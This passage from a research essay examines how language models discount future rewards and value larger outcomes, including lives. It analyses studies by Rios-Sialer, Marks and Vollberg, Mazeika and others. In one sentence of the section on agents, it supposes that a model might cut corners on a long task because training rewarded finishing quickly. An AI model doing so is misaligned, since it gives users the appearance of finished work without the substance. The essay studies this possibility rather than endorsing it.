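This patience disappeared in most conditions of a second experiment with the two Qwen models, which varied the later reward for each question to find the amount at which the model switched from "now" to "later". The median k was above the human figure in six of eight conditions. For Qwen3-4B with its default instructions, it was 0.018, seven times the questionnaire result. In some conditions, most questions had no switching point. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning first, it turned down $620 in a week for $31 today, citing possible inflation. No plausible scale of time would explain that choice.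 In another case, the model chose "now" when the later reward was $924 and "later" when it was $925, after giving almost the same reasons both times.

*Sparks of Rationality*, published in January 2026, also found little order in the choices of smaller models. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters amounts under $100, with delays of up to 180 days. They modelled the chance of choosing the later reward as

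P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁ · delay + b₂ · premium)

where σ turns any number into a probability and the premium is the percentage by which the later reward is larger. A longer delay should require a larger premium. Most of the models didn't show this pattern, and Qwen3-4B showed the reverse, accepting smaller premiums for longer delays. Qwen3-8B came closest to orderly discounting.

Part of the disorder may come from the choice of amounts. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a model would need a premium of about 2.5 per cent to wait 180 days, but nearly all the premiums that Tak and colleagues offered were larger, many of them over 20 per cent. A model as patient as those in *EconEvals* would take the later reward almost every time, so its answers would be weak evidence about the effect of delay. The choice of amounts can't explain Qwen3-4B's reversed pattern, though. The formula also can't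 test for compressed time, because it makes the required premium rise in a straight line with delay, which is what the standard hyperbola implies, apart from a constant.

### Choosing under a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also used their investment prompts to test whether models take account of a deadline. Each prompt offers a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000), and most prompts state a date by which the household wants the benefit. If that date is one, two or five years away, the six-month option is correct because only it pays in time. Each of 30 models answered 960 prompts, which varied in deadline, amounts, wording and order of options. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year option.

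| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 42% | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 months | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

In about half of the cases, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model in which the researchers had studied the internal layout of time horizons, chose an investment that could not pay out by the deadline. With deadlines of one to five years, it almost always chose whichever of the two investments was presented first, and it chose the same investment in both orders at most 6 per cent of the time. The size of the reward made almost no difference.

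Several frontier models, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose correctly 95 to 100 per cent of the time at these deadlines. The Claude models chose the ten-year option in 0 to 3 per cent of cases for every deadline below ten years, and in about 99 per cent at ten years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute this jump to a cutoff rule of choosing the short-term option for any deadline below ten years. But the larger reward arrives at exactly ten years, so correct reasoning would produce the same jump. Moving the payment to seven or fifteen years would distinguish the two explanations, because a fixed cutoff would stay at ten years.

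The researchers' other evidence for a cutoff is that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became sensitive to the order of the options when the deadline was 20 or 50 years away. At those deadlines both options pay in time, so the deadline no longer settles the choice. Both models were just as sensitive to order without a deadline. Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year option 94 per cent of the time when it came second and 17 per cent when it came first. Sonnet 4.6 may have understood the deadlines but had no firm preference between the investments.

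Claude Opus 4.7's answers did not change when the deadline moved from one year to two, but every answer reversed when it moved from five years to ten. This jump at ten years does not fit a smooth logarithmic scale. Both changes double the deadline, so they should shift the model's choice about equally if that choice depends gradually on the deadline's position on such a scale.

A model might instead use a logarithmic scale to pick the payment date nearest the deadline. Five years differs from ten years by a factor of two and from six months by a factor of ten, so with a five-year deadline this rule would favour the ten-year option. Opus 4.7 never chose that option at that deadline, and GPT-5.4 chose it 3 per cent of the time. Or the model might use the scale only to judge whether the payment comes before the deadline. The test can't exclude this, because even a model with human-like noise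 in its scale would rarely confuse five years with ten. Deadlines of nine and eleven years would be more informative.

Qwen3-4B, the older version of the small model, came closer to responding gradually. It chose the ten-year option more often as the deadline grew from six months to five years, passing 50 per cent at just under a year. If it simply chose the payment date nearest the deadline, it would switch at 2.2 years on a logarithmic scale and 5.25 years on a linear one, so the logarithmic prediction is closer. But Qwen3-4B also chose the ten-year option 99 per cent of the time when there was no deadline, and that preference could have made it switch earlier whatever scale it used. Neither scale explains why it chose the ten-year option 42 per cent of the time when the deadline was one month.

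### Other causes of a hyperbolic curve

Even a perfect hyperbola would not prove that a model compresses time, because the model might instead be allowing for the risk that the later reward never arrives. Suppose a payment is equally likely to come from a reliable source, with a 1 per cent chance of default each month, or an unreliable one, with a 20 per cent chance. The chance that the money is still coming is 90 per cent after one month, 51 per cent after ten and 18 per cent after a hundred. The average monthly rate of loss falls from 11 to 6.8 to 1.7 per cent, much as in the earlier table, because a source that has gone a hundred months without defaulting is almost certainly the reliable one.

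In 1998, the biologist Peter Sozou showed that this reasoning can produce an exact hyperbola. The monthly risk of losing the reward is called the hazard rate. If the hazard rate λ is constant but unknown, and a person's uncertainty about it follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the expected chance of receiving the reward is

∫ (1/k) · e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1 / (1 + kt)

with the integral running over all rates from zero upwards. Time is linear throughout. Models do mention this kind of risk. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month, it explained that the payer might default or the user might forget to claim the money. Such explanations don't always reflect what caused an answer, but they show that the question brings risk to mind even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

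Imitation of people is another possible cause. Training text contains many examples of human impatience, textbooks that describe hyperbolic discounting, and studies that report the questionnaires. A model could reproduce the human curve from this material without any compressed scale of its own. More capable models are better at imitating text, so imitation would also explain why the hyperbola fits them better.

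The effect of instructions supports this explanation. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt described a future-oriented decision-maker. The heroin-user instruction made Qwen3-4B more impatient on the standard questionnaire, as research on people would predict. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned in the same role, it chose the later reward on 22 of 27 questions and wrote about recovery and self-control. The models seem to draw on how texts describe each kind of person, since a fixed scale of time would not change with the role.

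A better test would measure the time scale separately, as Zauberman and colleagues did. A researcher could locate each delay along a model's internal direction for time horizons and recalculate its discount rates using those positions instead of months. If compressed time caused the hyperbola, the rates should become constant. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest describing discounting in terms of positions in the activations, but leave this for future work. They have shown that steering a model by pushing its activations along a time direction changes how often it favours the long term. They have not shown whether steering also changes the shape of the discount curve, which would be a further check.

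### Planning horizons and agents

Compressed time would not necessarily make a model neglect the distant future. On the hyperbola in the first table, moving a harm from year 50 to year 100 halves its weight. Under exponential discounting at 5 per cent a year, close to the rates in *EconEvals*, the same move divides its weight by 12. But the hyperbola discounts much more steeply over the first few years, so a planner that followed it would give up a great deal to avoid a short wait, yet care relatively little whether a distant harm came in 50 years or 100.

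The longest delay in the discounting studies is five years, and the deadline test pays out after ten years at most. All of these experiments involve money, which people can invest, so a positive interest rate is often sensible. The same rate might not suit decisions about health or environmental damage.

The reversals that hyperbolic discounting produces could matter more for agents, which make a series of decisions as time passes. An agent might plan to spend next week on thorough testing, then choose a quick fix when the week arrives. The studies above used single choices, which can't reveal a change of mind. Rios-Sialer and colleagues list multi-turn and agent settings among their open questions. An experiment could ask an agent to commit to a slow but better method over a quick one, then offer the quick one again just before the work starts. Comparing agents that see time pass with agents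 that get both offers at once would show whether agents reverse their choice because the work is near.

It is also unclear whether a model's answers about money predict how it behaves as an agent on tasks. A model that accepts a low interest rate on a user's behalf might still cut corners on a long task because its training rewarded finishing quickly. Such short-sightedness could occur with any internal scale of time.

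## How models value larger and smaller outcomes

Decisions with long-term consequences depend on how large the outcomes are as well as how far off they are. A planner that discounted delays sensibly could still make serious mistakes if it treated saving 20,000 lives as barely better than saving 10,000. People sometimes judge outcomes this way, and some studies suggest that language models do too, depending on how researchers pose the question.

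### Diminishing sensitivity in people

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory, in which each extra pound won or lost matters a little less than the one before, a pattern called diminishing sensitivity. In 1992 they estimated from people's choices that the value of a sum is proportional to the sum raised to a power of about 0.88. At that power, winning £200 is worth 1.84 times as much as winning £100, so the compression is mild.

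The curve can be much flatter for lives. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* describes evidence that compassion quickly levels off as the number of victims grows, and sometimes falls. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) found that people judged an intervention that saved a fixed number of lives as more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk. People also said a medical treatment must save many more lives to merit the same funding when the disease had more potential victims.

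A logarithmic scale of deaths would produce the first result. Saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 cuts the deaths to 6,500, which lowers their natural logarithm by 0.53. Saving 4,500 out of 250,000 lowers it by only 0.018, so the first rescue would seem 29 times as beneficial. But people may instead judge the proportion saved, which is 41 per cent in the first case and 1.8 per cent in the second.

The effect is also less well established than its fame suggests. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate it in *Numbing or sensitization?*. The entry *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* in FORRT's replication database lists the overall outcome as mixed, with three attempts at the first study finding the opposite effect.

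An article from the British Academy explains diminishing sensitivity by the death tolls people come across. Most fatal events kill few people, so someone who judges each toll against the others will distinguish small tolls well and large ones poorly. The frequency of numbers in text could shape a model's number scale in a similar way. A model trained on news reports might also pick up the same pattern for death tolls, though nobody seems to have tested this.

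### How good it would feel to win £12

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models how good or bad various gambling outcomes would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. The outcomes were wins and losses of 20 amounts from £0.20 to £12. For each of the nine post-trained models, they ran 30 simulated participants and fitted a power law

rating = β · x^ρ

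separately to gains and losses, where x is the amount, β is the size of the rating at £1 and ρ is the exponent. They don't claim that models feel anything. The table gives the exponents when each amount appeared in its own prompt.

| Model | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.24 | 0.15 |
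| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| *People, estimated from choices* | *0.88* | *0.88* |

The largest amount is 60 times the smallest. With the human exponent, it is 37 times as valuable. With Kimi's exponent for gains, its rating is only 2.3 times as high, and with GPT-4o mini's, it is 13 per cent higher. GPT-4o mini's exponent for losses, 0.01, is the lowest the fit allowed.

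A tenth model, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, had an exponent of about 0.07, so training a model to be an agreeable assistant probably isn't the only cause. That result comes from an earlier round with slightly different prompts.

β was also larger for gains than for losses in eight of the nine post-trained models. Gemini 3 Flash rated large wins at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway to the bottom. People usually weigh losses more heavily than gains when they choose, but about equally when they rate their feelings in the same task. An agent that relied on its own isolated ratings might therefore give too little weight to harms.

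I wouldn't read the exponents as a measure of how models value money, though, because the rating scale has a fixed maximum. Each prompt gives the model one amount, without indicating how large the others will be. If a model rated winning £1 million at 50 and smaller wins in proportion, it would rate £12 at 0.0006. Without the range, a model has to compress its ratings for those of small sums to be useful.

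### Separate and joint evaluation

Marks and Vollberg also tested two of the models in two other conditions. In one, the model still rated one amount at a time but could see its earlier ratings. In the other, it rated all the amounts in a single list. The ratings in the table are calculated from the fitted curves.

| Model and condition | Exponent for gains | Rating of a £0.20 win | Rating of a £12 win |
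|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, one at a time | 0.20 | 13 | 30 |
| Kimi K2.5, earlier ratings visible | 0.56 | 4 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.5, all together | 0.96 | 1 | 50 |
| GPT-5 nano, one at a time | 0.16 | 21 | 40 |
| GPT-5 nano, earlier ratings visible | 0.34 | 12 | 48 |
| GPT-5 nano, all together | 0.98 | 0.3 | 18 |

Joint evaluation made the ratings almost proportional to the money. For losses, the exponents rose to 0.87 and 0.98. When the researchers replaced the gambles with percentage moves in a share price, the exponents rose from 0.26–0.43 in isolation to 0.98–0.99 in joint evaluation.

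This result counts against a fixed perceptual limit. If a model's internal scale compressed the larger amounts so much that the differences between them were lost, listing more amounts in the prompt would not restore those differences, and the ratings would stay compressed. The models must have had the exact amounts available all along, as the evidence for exact digit codes suggests.

The joint ratings don't necessarily show what the models value. Kimi seems to have given the largest amount a 50 and scaled the rest to match, which is arithmetic on the written numbers. Copying each amount as its own rating would also produce a perfectly linear pattern. Checks for suspect answers, including copied amounts, flagged more than a negligible number only in GPT-5 nano's joint condition, and removing the flagged answers left the conclusions unchanged. Writing a list may also encourage a model to spread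 its ratings out. The condition with visible earlier ratings avoids that problem, but its exponents rose only part of the way, and individual runs ranged from nearly straight lines to near-steps.

People show a related effect. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee proposed that some attributes are hard to judge alone and affect evaluations only when people can compare options. A person offered one dictionary with 10,000 entries may have little idea whether that is a lot. Marks and Vollberg suggest that models, like people, construct a valuation when asked instead of looking one up.

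*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) also finds that models' answers depend on how the question is asked. It tests whether their judgments about flights, apartment rentals and hotel rooms could all come from one scale of value in dollars, and finds that they could not.

### From ratings to gambles

If the isolated ratings guided decisions, models would be extraordinarily cautious. At Kimi's exponent of 0.20, a coin toss for £12 or nothing is worth the same as a certain

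12 × 0.5^(1/0.20) = £0.375

so Kimi should take 38p over a gamble worth £6 on average.

Marks and Vollberg offered the models choices between 50:50 gambles and sure amounts. Kimi, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash took the gamble 94 to 99.9 per cent of the time when it had the higher expected value, and at most 10 per cent of the time when it had the lower. The other four were less consistent. GPT-4o mini took the gamble 54 per cent of the time when it had the lower expected value. When the two options had equal expected value, most models preferred the sure amount. This fits models valuing each extra unit of money slightly less than the last, but not the much steeper decline that an exponent of 0.20 would produce.

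The researchers also tried to predict each simulated participant's choices from its own ratings. For the two models tested in every condition, the ratings generally predicted choices no better than formulas based on money alone. For Kimi in isolation, ratings predicted 78 per cent of choices, compared with 93 per cent for prospect theory. The exception was Kimi with its earlier ratings visible. In that condition, the ratings predicted choices better than formulas fitted to all the runs together, but not better than formulas fitted to each run separately.

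A choice always involves comparing at least two amounts, so it resembles joint evaluation more than rating one amount in isolation. Marks and Vollberg therefore do not conclude that ratings and choices draw on separate values. This suggests that when a model scores policies one at a time, its scores may fail to reflect differences in the scale of long-term consequences that would affect its judgments if it compared the policies directly.

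### Logarithmic curves for lives

Mazeika and colleagues, whose *Utility Engineering* reported hyperbolic discounting in GPT-4o, also studied how models value different quantities of a good. Each outcome was a number of units of something, such as lives in a particular country. The models chose which of two outcomes they preferred, in both orders. The researchers assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from choice to choice along a bell curve, and found the averages μ and spreads σ that best explained the choices:

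P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

They then fitted a logarithmic curve to the averages for each good:

U(N) = a · ln N + b

Mazeika and colleagues assumed that a model's score for a good depends on the logarithm of the amount. A logarithmic curve closely matched GPT-4o's scores for different amounts of wellbeing, but they don't report how well a straight line or power law would fit. They also left out any good for which the curve's mean squared error exceeded 0.05, so the remaining goods were bound to fit well.

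If the logarithmic curve is taken at face value, going from 10 lives to 20 adds a · ln 2, or about 0.69a, and so does going from 10,000 to 20,000. Each extra life in the larger group would therefore count, on average, for a thousandth as much as each extra life in the smaller one.

But the scores come from how reliably a model prefers one outcome to another, so the method closely resembles Fechner's. If a model picks 20 lives over 10 as reliably as it picks 20,000 over 10,000, and the noise is constant, the gap in score between 10 and 20 lives will equal the gap between 10,000 and 20,000, however much the model values each life.

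*UtilityBench* (2026) illustrates a different reading. It fits a similar model to comparisons of how much is at stake in different cases and treats each score as the logarithm of a cost, so equal gaps in score mean equal ratios of cost. Applied to the curve for lives, that gives

worth = e^(a · ln N + b) = e^b · N^a

which is a power law with exponent a. If a is 1, saving 20,000 lives is worth exactly twice as much as saving 10,000. The conversion is only approximate here, because the two models of choice make slightly different assumptions about noise. Still, the same choices can support a logarithmic value or a linear one, and the good fit can't decide between them.

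### Tests with different numbers of people

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested most directly whether models respond to numbers at all. They repeated the choice method with seven newer models, using outcomes such as saving 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people of one nationality. Within each group, scores almost always rose with the number saved, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. The models clearly prefer saving more to saving fewer, but a rank correlation doesn't measure how much more they value the larger outcome.

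Zhou and Ackerman fitted the scores for each list of outcomes separately, so a point on one list may not equal a point on another. On the animal list, which included humans, Kimi K2.5 scored saving two humans at 1.82 and saving sixty at 2.36, a rise of 0.54. On the list about religious groups, its scores ran from −2.27 for one Christian to 2.29 for 1,000 Hindus. If that rise is logarithmic and mostly due to the numbers, a thirtyfold increase should add about 2.2 points, four times what it added for humans. Perhaps two humans already beat almost everything else on the animal list, which leaves few close choices to separate them from sixty.

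They also tested whether the preferences affect behaviour. They told models that if their essay, translation or other writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Work done under a direct instruction to make an effort won 76.8 per cent of its comparisons. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than having nothing at stake. The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference of any kind, so the result doesn't show insensitivity to scale in particular, but it is a reason to doubt that a utility curve fitted to forced choices will predict how a model acts.

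Two other studies vary the numbers too little to show whether models value outcomes on a logarithmic scale. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tests the preference for saving more lives in over 100 languages, with one to five characters on each side. A model could pass by always choosing the larger group. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences between countries shift with the context of deployment, but it uses only single deaths averted and single years of life added.

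None of these experiments varies the number of future people, so they don't show how a model would compare a harm to a thousand people in 2200 with a harm to a million.

### Misreading a number or valuing more of it less

A model could undervalue large outcomes because it underestimates their size, which would be an error on any view of ethics. It could also represent their size correctly but give less value to each additional unit. This is sometimes reasonable. For example, a second million pounds changes a person's life less than the first. Valuing additional lives less is harder to defend, since the ten-thousandth person saved benefits as much as the first, but it is still a view about value rather than a mistake about quantity.

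Testing models on gambles over lives would help to establish whether the logarithmic curve describes how they value lives. One such gamble is an even chance of saving 100 or 10,000 people. A model that values lives equally should rate this as highly as saving 5,050 people for certain, while one with logarithmic values should rate it only as highly as saving 1,000 for certain. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models score a lottery closer to the weighted average of its outcomes' scores, so the figure of 1,000 follows from their account.

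A preference for the 1,000 could still come from a compressed perception of the numbers rather than a belief that additional lives add less value. Dividing the same total in different ways would help to distinguish these explanations. An agent that scores each rescue by ln(1 + N) and adds up the scores will prefer four separate rescues of ten people (9.6) to one rescue of 10,000 (9.2). Someone who sincerely believes that additional lives add less would apply that belief to the total number of people, and so would choose the 10,000. If a model valued the same 10,000 people differently when the prompt described them as a thousand groups of ten, that belief could not explain the difference.
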